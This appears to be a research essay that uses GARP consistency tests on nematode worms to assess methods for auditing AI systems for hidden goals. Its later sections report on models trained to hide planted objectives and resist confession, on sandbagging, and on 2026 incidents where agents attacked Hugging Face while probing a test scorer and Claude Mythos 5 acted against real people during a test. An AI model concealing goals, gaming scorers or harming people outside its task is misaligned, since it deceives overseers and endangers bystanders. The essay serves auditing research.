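The test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which compares choices that someone makes at different prices. Suppose a shopper has $8 a week to spend on fruit. In the first week, oranges cost $2 each and apples $1, and the shopper buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. In the second week, the prices swap, and the shopper buys 2 oranges and 3 apples.

These purchases violate GARP. In the first week, the second week's basket would have cost only $7, so the shopper could have bought it plus another apple. If more fruit is always better, buying the first basket instead shows that the shopper preferred it. But in the second week the first basket would have cost $7, and by the same reasoning the shopper preferred the second. No utility function can rank each basket above the other.

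Violations can also be indirect, when a chain of choices leads from one basket through others and back to the first. If a set of choices contains neither kind of violation, some utility function fits all of them. Economists measure how severe violations are with an index named after Sydney Afriat. This shopper scores 7/8, because the contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than seven-eighths of the budget.

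### Two streams of bacteria

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues reported what they believe is the first GARP test on an invertebrate. They used a small chip in which two streams of liquid flow side by side. Suction holds the worm by its middle at the boundary, while its head swings freely between the streams. One stream carries *Comamonas*, a bacterium on which worms grow quickly, and the other carries *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow a little more slowly.

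A worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and electrodes in the chip count these contractions, called pumps. Pumps take the place of money. The price of a food is the number of pumps needed to swallow a given number of bacteria, so halving the density of a stream doubles its price. The worm's mouth can be in only one stream at a time, so a pump spent on one food can't be spent on the other. Some worms pump much more than others, so Katzen and colleagues analysed the share of pumps that went to each food.

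The researchers tested 203 worms for 12 minutes each, using seven combinations of food densities. Each combination corresponds to one budget line, the set of all baskets a shopper could buy at given prices. About half the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, and the rest had eaten only *E. coli*.

At equal densities, worms preferred *Comamonas*, and those that already knew both foods preferred it more strongly. The share of pumps on *Comamonas* rose as it became denser relative to *B. simplex*. When it was dilute enough, the worms fed mostly on *B. simplex*. Neither group's average choices violated GARP.

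The choices also closely fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

*U* = [β*H*^ρ + (1 − β)*M*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*H* and *M* are the amounts of *Comamonas* and *B. simplex* that the worm eats, β is the weight it gives to *Comamonas*, and ρ measures how readily it replaces one food with the other. Experience with both foods raised β and ρ.

### How hard the test was to pass

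Katzen and colleagues calculated that a chooser splitting its pumps at random, with every split equally likely, would pass the consistency test on their seven budget lines 87% of the time. If a utility maximiser always passes, then passes by both groups of worms raise the probability that the worms are maximisers rather than random choosers from 50% to only 57%.

Katzen and colleagues also considered a harder test with eleven budget lines, which economists have used on people. A random chooser passes it only 6% of the time. They did not run this test on worms, but predicted what worms would choose from a curve fitted to their responses at the seven original combinations. They estimated the probability of a pass at 98% or more.

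The consistency is also in the group's average choices, not in those of any single worm. Each worm faced only one combination of densities, because feeding makes a worm less hungry and could change its preferences, and consistency can't be tested with a single choice. Average choices can be consistent even when those of many individuals are not. Suppose half of all shoppers behave like the one above, and the other half spend everything on whichever fruit is cheaper. The average basket is then 1.5 oranges and 5 apples in the first week, and 5 oranges and 1.5 apples in the second. These averages satisfy GARP, although half the shoppers violate it.

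Katzen and colleagues also conclude that worms obey the law of demand, because when only one food was available, the amount worms ate fell by about 2% for each 1% rise in its price. Half of this effect follows from the definitions. The amount eaten is the number of pumps multiplied by the food's density, and the price is 1 divided by the density, so a worm that pumped at a constant rate would eat about 1% less for each 1% rise in price. The other half is the worm's own response, since worms pump more in denser food.

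### Any steady response passes

Katzen and colleagues proved that a worm can satisfy GARP by following a very simple rule, which is to keep the share of its pumps that take in *Comamonas* the same, or raise it, as *Comamonas* becomes relatively denser. Take two combinations whose budget lines cross, so that *Comamonas* is denser in the second and *B. simplex* is denser in the first. To violate GARP directly, the worm would have to eat more *Comamonas* in the first than in the second. The amount it eats is its share of pumps multiplied by the density, so a worm following the rule eats more *Comamonas* in the second and cannot commit a direct violation. With only two goods, indirect violations cannot occur without direct ones.

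The curve that Katzen and colleagues fitted to the worms always rises. As they acknowledge, this practically guaranteed the result on the eleven lines.

The proof also applies to a chooser whose share of time in each stream never changes. For example, a pendulum with a tiny pump at its tip could spend half its time in each stream. It could not sense food, but it would pass GARP on any number of budget lines. Real worms do respond to food density, but GARP does not measure that difference.

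The good fit to a human utility function is weak evidence for a similar reason. A worm that maximised this function would divide its pumps according to this equation:

log (pumps on *Comamonas* / pumps on *B. simplex*) = [log (β/(1 − β)) + ρ log (density ratio)] / (1 − ρ)

The density ratio is the density of *Comamonas* divided by that of *B. simplex*. With β and ρ both at 0.5, the worm would spend two-thirds of its pumps on *Comamonas* if *Comamonas* were twice as dense as *B. simplex*. The equation gives an S-shaped curve when the share of pumps is plotted against the logarithm of the density ratio. Katzen and colleagues had already fitted this type of curve to the worms' responses without assuming any utility. Describing the worm as an agent and describing it as a device therefore give the same equation with different names for the two constants, so no record of these choices could favour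 one description over the other.

A referee for Katzen and colleagues suggested that worms might simply follow the concentration of one odour that both foods release, without treating the foods as different. In reply, Katzen and colleagues showed that *B. simplex* gives off three compounds that *Comamonas* does not, and that worms feed more slowly on whichever of the two is unfamiliar. This is good evidence that worms can tell the foods apart, but it doesn't show that they use the distinction when they choose between the streams. A worm that followed a single odour would still pass the test.

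| Chooser | Result of the two-food test |
|---|---|
| Splits its pumps at random for each combination | Passes 87% of the time on seven lines, 6% on eleven |
| Swings evenly between the streams whatever they contain | Always passes |
| Leans further towards one stream as the ratio of a single odour increases | Always passes |
| Maximises a utility function that values both foods | Always passes |
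| Feeds less from a stream as it becomes relatively denser | Can fail |

### What the worm might be maximising

Katzen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of rationality: making consistent choices, reaching decisions by logical reasoning, and choosing what increases fitness. A chooser can be rational in any one of these senses without the others. GARP tests only for consistent choices, and the researchers do not claim that worms reason about food or choose what is best for them.

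Their data even count against the obvious candidates for the worm's goal, because the worms nearly always ate some of both bacteria. A worm that wanted as much *Comamonas* as possible would feed only from that stream, and one that wanted as much food as possible would feed only from the denser stream. A worm that wanted to grow as fast as possible would do nearly the same as the second, because worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on *Comamonas* and 0.43 on *B. simplex*, so a modest difference in density outweighs the difference in quality.

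The worms might benefit from a mixed diet, or they might keep checking the other stream in case something better appears. But the same referee pointed out that worms have a strong drive to keep swinging their heads and that the clamp prevents them from crawling away. Katzen and colleagues accept that such constraints could explain the mixture. If so, part of the fitted utility function reflects these constraints rather than what the worm values.

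The worms pumped at about the same rate in both foods and showed their preference by keeping their heads longer on one side. This is the weathervaning movement with the body held still. Katzen and colleagues propose that neurons responding to the loss of an attractive smell shorten a head bend, while neurons responding to its arrival extend it. If the combined effect grows steadily with the difference between the streams, the worm's choices satisfy GARP without the worm calculating utility.

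Katzen and colleagues looked for a sign of utility in AWC, one of the neurons that cut head bends short. AWC responded within seconds when *Comamonas* gave way to *B. simplex*, and more strongly in worms that had experience with both foods. But across the seven combinations, its activity did not track the worm's preference for *Comamonas*, the value of either food, or the utility that the fitted function assigned to the worm's choices. Its activity was highest when the densities were about equal. Katzen and colleagues suggest that AWC signals differences in quality, which matter most when the foods do not differ in density. With only seven points per group, the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation, and another referee thought that the graph for experienced worms did show a link with preference. The experiment also does not settle whether several neurons represent utility together.

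A later study from the same laboratory shows how behaviour can fit an economic model even when the animal doesn't compare its options. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025), in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, used an antibiotic to make *Comamonas* cells grow into long filaments, which are harder to swallow. They put normal bacteria in one arm of a T-shaped maze and elongated bacteria in the other. At equal densities, about 55% of the worms on food were on the normal bacteria. The worms showed no preference when the elongated bacteria were 1.5 times as dense as the normal ones, and most were on the elongated bacteria when those were twice as dense.

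Millet and colleagues concluded that the extra effort reduces the value of the food by a third. They predicted that worms would also be indifferent at two other pairs of densities with the same ratio and found no significant preference at either. This is modest support, because the preference was small to begin with and a small preference can easily fail to reach significance.

They then filmed single worms on patches of each food. The worms left elongated bacteria sooner but entered both kinds of patch at the same rate. A worm that judges only its current patch, and leaves sooner if feeding goes badly, would therefore produce the result in the maze. One of their referees considered this a simpler explanation than discounting. Millet and colleagues agreed that worms probably behave this way, but replied that some standard experiments on effort in rodents and people also amount to a choice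 between staying and leaving.

### Odours that worms rank in a circle

The chip experiment offered only two foods, so it could not have revealed a circular preference, in which worms prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, looked for such preferences. They placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with different attractants near the edge and counted how many reached each. Five odours and two salts at various strengths, plus a blank, made 28 options, and they tested all 378 pairs.

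In more than 85% of pairs, worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly on its own. Most of the 3,276 possible sets of three options had too little data to classify, but 351 gave a statistically clear result. Of the 243 of these that contained three different chemicals, 3% formed a complete circle, in which worms preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Milder failures were more common, such as a preference for the best option over the worst that was weaker than the preferences between neighbouring options. Iwanir and colleagues put the total share of intransitive cases at about 10–15%, but caution that it depends heavily on which chemicals are in the set.

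Researchers adjusted the doses of three odours to produce a reliable cycle of preferences in worms. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

A group can produce a circle like this even if each member's preferences are consistent. If a third of the worms rank three odours T, I, D, a third rank them I, D, T, and a third rank them D, T, I, then two-thirds prefer T to I, two-thirds prefer I to D, and two-thirds prefer D to T. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most now chose diacetyl, so they had not been a minority with a stable preference for trimethylthiazole. Katzen and colleagues' experiment had no comparable check on individual worms.

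The circle arises because one odour interferes with another. When the air in the dish contained diacetyl, worms that normally approach trimethylthiazole crawled away from it. Trimethylthiazole in the air had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. Iwanir and colleagues traced the interference to AWA, a pair of neurons that detect both odours. AWA responded less to trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even in clean air, which suggests that AWA normally masks a weak repulsion from other neurons. Mutants without ODR-10, AWA's receptor for diacetyl, still approached trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was in the air.

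Given this explanation, one could argue that the worm's choices are consistent by counting trimethylthiazole in clean air and trimethylthiazole in air full of diacetyl as different options, so that the worm never faced the same option twice. But dividing the options finely enough can make any choices consistent, and then the test rules nothing out. An analyst should therefore fix the list of options before seeing the results.

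### When a third odour changes the choice

Iwanir and colleagues found that adding a third odour reversed worms' preference between two others, which should not happen if their choices are consistent. With a blank as the third option, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the blank, about twice as many went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol, although only about 10% of the worms chose trimethylthiazole.

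Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, studied when a third odour changes worms' preference between two others. They let 200 to 400 worms at a time choose between a more attractive odour A and a less attractive odour B, and added odour C at increasing concentrations. In most odour combinations, the preference for A over B did not change significantly. It weakened, and sometimes reversed, when C acted on a neuron that detected A but not B.

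For example, both AWC neurons detect benzaldehyde, only one of them detects butanone, and the AWA neurons detect pyrazine. Adding butanone weakened the worms' preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine. In mutants whose two AWC neurons both detect butanone, the preference reversed at a lower concentration. When odour A was trimethylthiazole, which all four neurons detect, butanone had a consistent effect in the mutants but not in normal worms.

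Cohen and colleagues explain this with a model in which a neuron divides its response to each odour by the total strength of all the odours it detects. As a simplified example, let the response to an odour be its strength divided by 1 plus that total. Benzaldehyde with a strength of 3 then produces a response of 3/4, or 0.75, and pyrazine with a strength of 1.5, detected by a different neuron, produces 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. If we add butanone with a strength of 2, which the first neuron also detects, the response to benzaldehyde falls to 3/6, or 0.5, while the response to pyrazine stays at 0.6, so the worm switches its preference from benzaldehyde to pyrazine.

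They chose the model's parameters so that its output would resemble the data, instead of fitting them, and had to assume that one AWC neuron matters more than the other for benzaldehyde. But the model yielded a new prediction, that an odour acting only on the other AWC neuron would weaken the preference for isoamyl alcohol over pyrazine. They tested this and found a significant effect at the highest of five concentrations.

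The reversal would make sense if benzaldehyde and butanone together signalled something harmful. Cohen and colleagues tested this by putting both odours in the same spot, and worms preferred the mixture to benzaldehyde alone. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from limits on the nervous system. A worm detects many odours with few neurons, which may cause some interference between odours.

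### Rejecting a food and then accepting it

A worm may also appear inconsistent because its needs have changed. Haley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accept-reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study*, put single worms in an arena with 19 small, identical patches of *E. coli* and filmed them for an hour. When the bacteria were fairly dilute, worms entered several patches and left each within two minutes. Later they settled on a patch like those they had rejected, often for tens of minutes. They made about 5 to 19 short visits on average before settling, depending on the bacterial density.

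On many of the short visits, worms slowed sharply at the edge of the patch, so they had probably detected the bacteria. Worms repeatedly rejected a patch before accepting it even when it was the only one in the arena, so the pattern did not depend on having other patches to visit.

In Haley and colleagues' model, the probability that a worm stays on a patch rose with the patch's density and the time since the worm had last fed. It fell if the last patch the worm had visited, or the last one it had fed on, was denser. To test whether hunger mattered, the researchers kept worms without food for three hours beforehand, and these worms accepted dilute patches immediately. In two-hour experiments, time since feeding predicted the worms' decisions but time since being moved to the arena did not, so stress from the move is an unlikely explanation.

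The worm's choices are inconsistent only if an analyst lists the options as "this patch" and "keep looking" and leaves out hunger and recent experience. Wentworth's financial markets pose the same problem for theories of expected utility, because their preferences also depend on history. Researchers can justify the longer description independently, unlike the defence of the odour circle, by changing a worm's hunger and predicting what it will do.

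### What passing or failing says about a goal

Passing GARP shows that some utility function describes a set of choices. It doesn't show that anything inside the chooser represents that function, or identify what the chooser is seeking. The worms' choices in the chip are compatible with seeking nutrition, seeking a smell, or following a fixed rule for bending the head.

A worm that wanted only the smell of food and one that wanted nutrition would both pass GARP, so an experiment that separates these possibilities would be more informative than testing more budget lines. Millet and colleagues' elongated bacteria would suit such an experiment well. When a paralysing chemical trapped worms at the first patch they reached, equal numbers ended up on normal and elongated bacteria, so the two probably smell alike from a distance. In the chip, a worm that wanted only the smell should divide its time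 evenly between them, while one that wanted nutrition should shift towards the normal bacteria as it fed.

Failing a consistency test is also poor evidence that a goal is absent. Worms in the odour experiments crawled reliably to diacetyl, which they detect with a known receptor, ODR-10. Their choices were inconsistent because signals interfered with each other in the sensory neurons, so the worms could have a goal but perceive the options badly. A method that attributed goals only to consistent choosers would reject these worms, and it might favour mutants that detect less. Mutants without ODR-10 are poor at finding diacetyl, and diacetyl does not turn them away from trimethylthiazole, so they should rank the three odours without contradiction and appear more rational than normal worms.

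## What calibration on organisms would mean for auditing AI systems

A consistency test that ranks a worm with a missing receptor above a healthy one would be a poor tool for auditors, who investigate AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviour. Results from organisms suggest what auditors should require of a method before relying on it.

### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor needs to know a method's false alarm rate, which is the share of systems without a hidden goal that it flags, and its miss rate, which is the share of systems with one that it fails to flag. If hidden goals are uncommon, even a small false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 models out of 1,000 have a hidden goal. A method with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag 9 of the 10, along with about 50 models without one, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. With a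 false alarm rate of 0.5%, about 65% would be correct.

Establishing such a low false alarm rate takes many negative controls. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, an auditor would have to run the method on about 600 systems known to have no hidden goal and get no false alarms. With Adler's 40 mutant strains that swim without gathering around attractants, the same test could at best show that the rate is below about 7%, and only for bacteria.

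An auditor also needs a warning when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. *Agents and Devices* gives none, because it divides all the probability between the explanations the analyst supplied. One remedy is to compare the best candidate with a flexible predictor that assumes no goal. Suppose a system chooses between two options, and random guessing gives an average prediction error of 0.69 nats. The best candidate goal lowers the error to 0.60, while a neural network trained on similar records lowers it to 0.40. The candidate then accounts for less than a third of what can be predicted about the system. The auditor would know that the candidate had missed something, though not whether it was another goal or a habit.

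### Checks that the organisms suggest

Each of these checks comes from a case in which a plausible method gave, or would have given, a misleading answer about a bacterium, a worm or a droplet:

1. Name the baseline, and report the score against more than one. The best-scoring goal of the simplified bacterium changed when the baseline changed from coin flips to the cell's own default.
2. Include a strong device model, with the same inputs and as much memory as the agent model. A maze-solving droplet looks like an agent if the rival devices cannot sense acidity.
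3. Disturb sensors and goals separately. Worms without the temperature-sensing neuron AFD gather in the cold on some plates, but that does not show that they want to be cold.
4. Report how often a random system passes, and how often one with a fixed habit does. Random choosers passed the worms' seven-line consistency test 87% of the time.
5. Separate means from ends by making the suspected goal useless. Adler did this with mutants that swim towards sugar they cannot digest.
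6. Hold back some conditions and predict them in advance. "More salt" explains a worm's movements in a weak salt gradient and fails in a stronger one.
7. Look at single systems as well as averages, because a group can be consistent when its members are not.

The choice of baseline matters even more for language models. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), random choice has an entropy of 11.5 nats per token. A model whose own choices have an entropy of 1 nat could get a MEG score of up to 10.5 nats per token for the goal of writing fluent English. That score would obscure any sign of a hidden goal, just as the score for "keep swimming" obscured navigation in the bacterium.

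A better baseline might be the model before its last stage of training, or the same model with a neutral prompt. Comparing the model with its earlier version shows what the last stage of training changed, but misses any goal the model already had. Comparing prompts misses any goal the model pursues regardless of the prompt.

### What does not carry over

Bacteria and C. elegans are much simpler to describe than language models. An analyst can list a bacterium's actions in one line, whereas a language model's action might be an entire computer program. Biologists have no record of most of the environments in which these organisms evolved, but developers have records of how they trained a model. Developers therefore know more about what training favoured than biologists know about what evolution favoured. But a model can learn something other than what its trainers intended, which is one reason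 to audit it.

Language models can also describe their own goals, truthfully or not, and may recognise when they are being tested. Bacteria do not recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. A low miss rate on organisms therefore puts no limit on the miss rate for models that hide what they are doing.

These differences limit what success on organisms would prove about a method, but failure would still count against it. If a method attributes sugar-seeking to a mutant that cannot navigate, we have no good reason to trust it on a system with more actions, a less familiar mechanism and possibly an incentive to mislead. A defender could reply, as Filan did to Wentworth, that a very capable AI might be closer to an ideal agent than a bacterium is, so a method could fail on organisms with noisy behavior and still work on AI.

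Finding the cause of the failure would settle this. The bacterium's MEG score depended on the camera's frame rate, but a language model already produces text in separate steps, so that fault might matter less. The fault in the uniform baseline, however, gets worse with a language model. Auditors also have an experimental advantage over biologists, because they can copy a model, restart it from exactly the same state, read every internal value and change one thing at a time.

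### Models with a planted secret

The main alternative to calibrating on organisms is to train a model to hide something and test whether auditors can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors detected it. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and the teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

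In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

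The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its secret. Another language model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
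| Also push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Also make the model begin its replies with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Also make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Also make the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The tools in the last three rows had help from a second model, which wrote many varied prompts. Without that help, they did no better than chat. Even when a tool produced good evidence, the investigator often ignored it or drew the wrong conclusion. For example, transcripts of one model described its enthusiasm growing through each conversation, and the investigator mistook this for excessive agreement with users.

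The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents, and 22% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the more effective training against confession. On the hardest models, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who knew only the results for the easiest models would badly underestimate the miss rate on harder ones.

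Looking inside the models helped in some cases, but less than one might expect. One model was trained to express scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. But this model was one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools.

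These success rates measure misses but not false alarms, because every model had a planted secret. The investigator also succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right. If an investigator ignored the model and always submitted the same ten guesses, and five of them matched behaviours on the list of 14, it would succeed 36% of the time, about as often as the real investigator did with chat. The real investigator clearly used evidence, because its success with a single behaviour varied so much between tools. But measuring how much of its success came from guessing would require running it on Llama with nothing planted.

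There are signs that false alarms could be a problem. Models that the investigator pushed towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. Petri's transcripts led the investigator to look for self-preservation, which it otherwise almost never did.

This benchmark doesn't cover every form of concealment. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models and read their answers had too little information.

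### Planted goals and natural ones

When researchers plant a secret behaviour in a model, they have a clear answer against which to check an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 of their models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama. Biologists cannot make a comparable set of 56 organisms with 14 different goals chosen in advance.

However, planting a secret in a model may leave traces that make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. The models that learned from documents had also read descriptions of their own behaviour. The investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs when it had these models continue plain text, with a second model writing the prompts. It might have been recovering those descriptions, which would not be possible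 for a goal that nobody had described.

Most of the planted secrets are also habits rather than goals. A model that becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on need not be pursuing anything. Even when the description mentions a goal, such as making users emotionally attached, it records what the researchers trained for, much like the selected-effect answer for a bacterium. It remains open whether the model has that goal or merely writes the kind of sentence its training examples contained, just as it is open whether a cell's goal is food or receptor binding.

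Worms offer a useful compromise because an experimenter can set a worm's preferred temperature, but evolution built the machinery that stores and uses it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model that acquires a goal from rewards alone, without reading a description of it. If a method found most secrets planted in AI models but could not distinguish worms raised at 15°C from those raised at 25°C, that would be reason to suspect it was detecting traces left by the planting process rather than the goals themselves.

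### Scoring the goal-directedness of language models

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a model pursues any goal at all. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compared how likely a policy is to arise from solving for a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to arise from choosing actions at random. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, solved half of them, filled in random actions for the rest, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in place, which the random policies did more often.

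Xu and Rivera used a much looser analogy for language models. They trained versions of Llama 2 on mathematics problems. Some versions got feedback on every token, and others on only one or ten random tokens. Sparse feedback stood in for a distant goal. A classifier using the models' internal activity could separate the versions, including on a second set of problems. But this shows only that the classifier could detect how a model had been trained. Nobody had established that the models with sparse feedback were more goal-directed, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish.

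Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed a different problem, which is that a system may fail because it lacks ability rather than motivation. Their score is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it could measure only with some error. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. With three to choose from, two random blocks reach 15 centimetres on average and the best two reach 16.25. A model that measures well enough to average 16.2 centimetres but actually averages 15.9 gains 0.9 centimetres over random choice when it could have gained 1.2, so its score is 0.75.

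Everitt and colleagues measured each model's ability by asking it to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In March and April 2025 they tested eight models, all since overtaken. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of the models.

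This score takes ability into account, but it uses only one baseline, and the first check requires more than one. Its main weakness for an auditor is that it covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, which conflicts with careful measurement. A low score might therefore mean that a model has little motivation or that it is pursuing a different goal.

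Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements a model took when it could stop at any time, as a sign of persistence. Some weaker models scored high by accident because they got stuck repeating the same action, much as a mutant bacterium that never tumbles seems persistent because it keeps swimming. Everitt and colleagues reported medians to reduce this effect.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating goals from beliefs. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, move through grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched a key and reached the goal every time.

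They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. This is a good test of whether the model treats the key only as a means to an end, and the results suggest that the goal in the prompt was not the only influence on it. Arghal and colleagues think the model may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having. The attraction might be a weak goal or a mere association, and moving the key further away would help to distinguish them. If the model has a goal of collecting keys, it should take a short detour more often than a long one.

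Arghal and colleagues examined the model's beliefs by training a small neural network to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The decoded maps were correct for roughly 70% of squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. But an auditor would want the same figure for shuffled maps, because placing the goal at random in an open grid makes any given move correct about half the time. The 58% may therefore be only a little better than chance. The rates above 80% in grids with few walls are more convincing.

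It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the researchers decoded. Its moves did not change when they altered its internal activity at a single layer, but did change when they altered all the layers together at certain points in the text. Albantakis raised the same doubt about her animats.

### Explaining what AI agents did in 2026

People also attribute goals to AI systems after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's later *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked.

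The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to go through it, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, they had a good reason to doubt the theft explanation. The agents under investigation had already worked out how to produce correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them, a problem that more answers would not have solved.

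The agents may have tried to understand the scorer only to get a passing score, or they may have come to pursue that understanding for its own sake. To test this, an experimenter could tell some copies of the agents that the scorer accepts any correct answer. Copies that wanted only to pass should then submit their answers and stop studying the scorer. Some agents also took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, which is hard to explain if each wanted only its own passing score. They might have valued the group's success or just gone along with the others. To find out which, the experimenter could have the other agents propose a plan that would clearly harm the group's chances and see whether new agents still joined.

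Another incident that month raises the same question as the worms without AFD. During a test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The model may have wrongly believed the people were fictional, or it may have cared about completing its task whether or not they were real.

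Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

These results are evidence that an honest mistake was not the whole explanation. They do not rule out a mistaken belief, because Mythos 5 might have reasoned differently during the task than when answering a question. The results also weaken one of the first objections to the E-Coli Test, that we can ask people what they want but cannot ask bacteria. Mythos 5 could answer questions about harm, but its answers predicted its actions poorly.

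A more direct test would manipulate the belief, as biologists manipulate an organism's sensor. Researchers could look for internal activity that distinguishes real people from fictional ones in harmless conversations, then shift that activity during the task. If the model stopped attacking when they shifted the activity towards "real", its belief had affected its behaviour. If it kept attacking, indifference would be the better explanation, provided that the same shift changed its behaviour in other situations.

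A third possibility is that the goal distorts the belief. A model might accept poor reasons for thinking that people are simulated because believing this lets it carry on with its task, which would fit the invalid reasons that Mythos 5 gave. The same question arises for four other incidents that Anthropic reported, in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. To test for this, researchers could present equally strong evidence that the surroundings are real in two kinds of task, one where recognising this would help the model succeed and one where it would get in the way. A model whose goal distorts its judgement should ignore the evidence mainly in the second kind, while a model that is simply bad at judging evidence should do equally badly in both.

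XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. Researchers could compare old and new models in scenarios that both groups of models rate as equally likely to be real, and check those ratings against the models' internal activity. If the newer models still attacked less, recognising the test could not fully explain the improvement.
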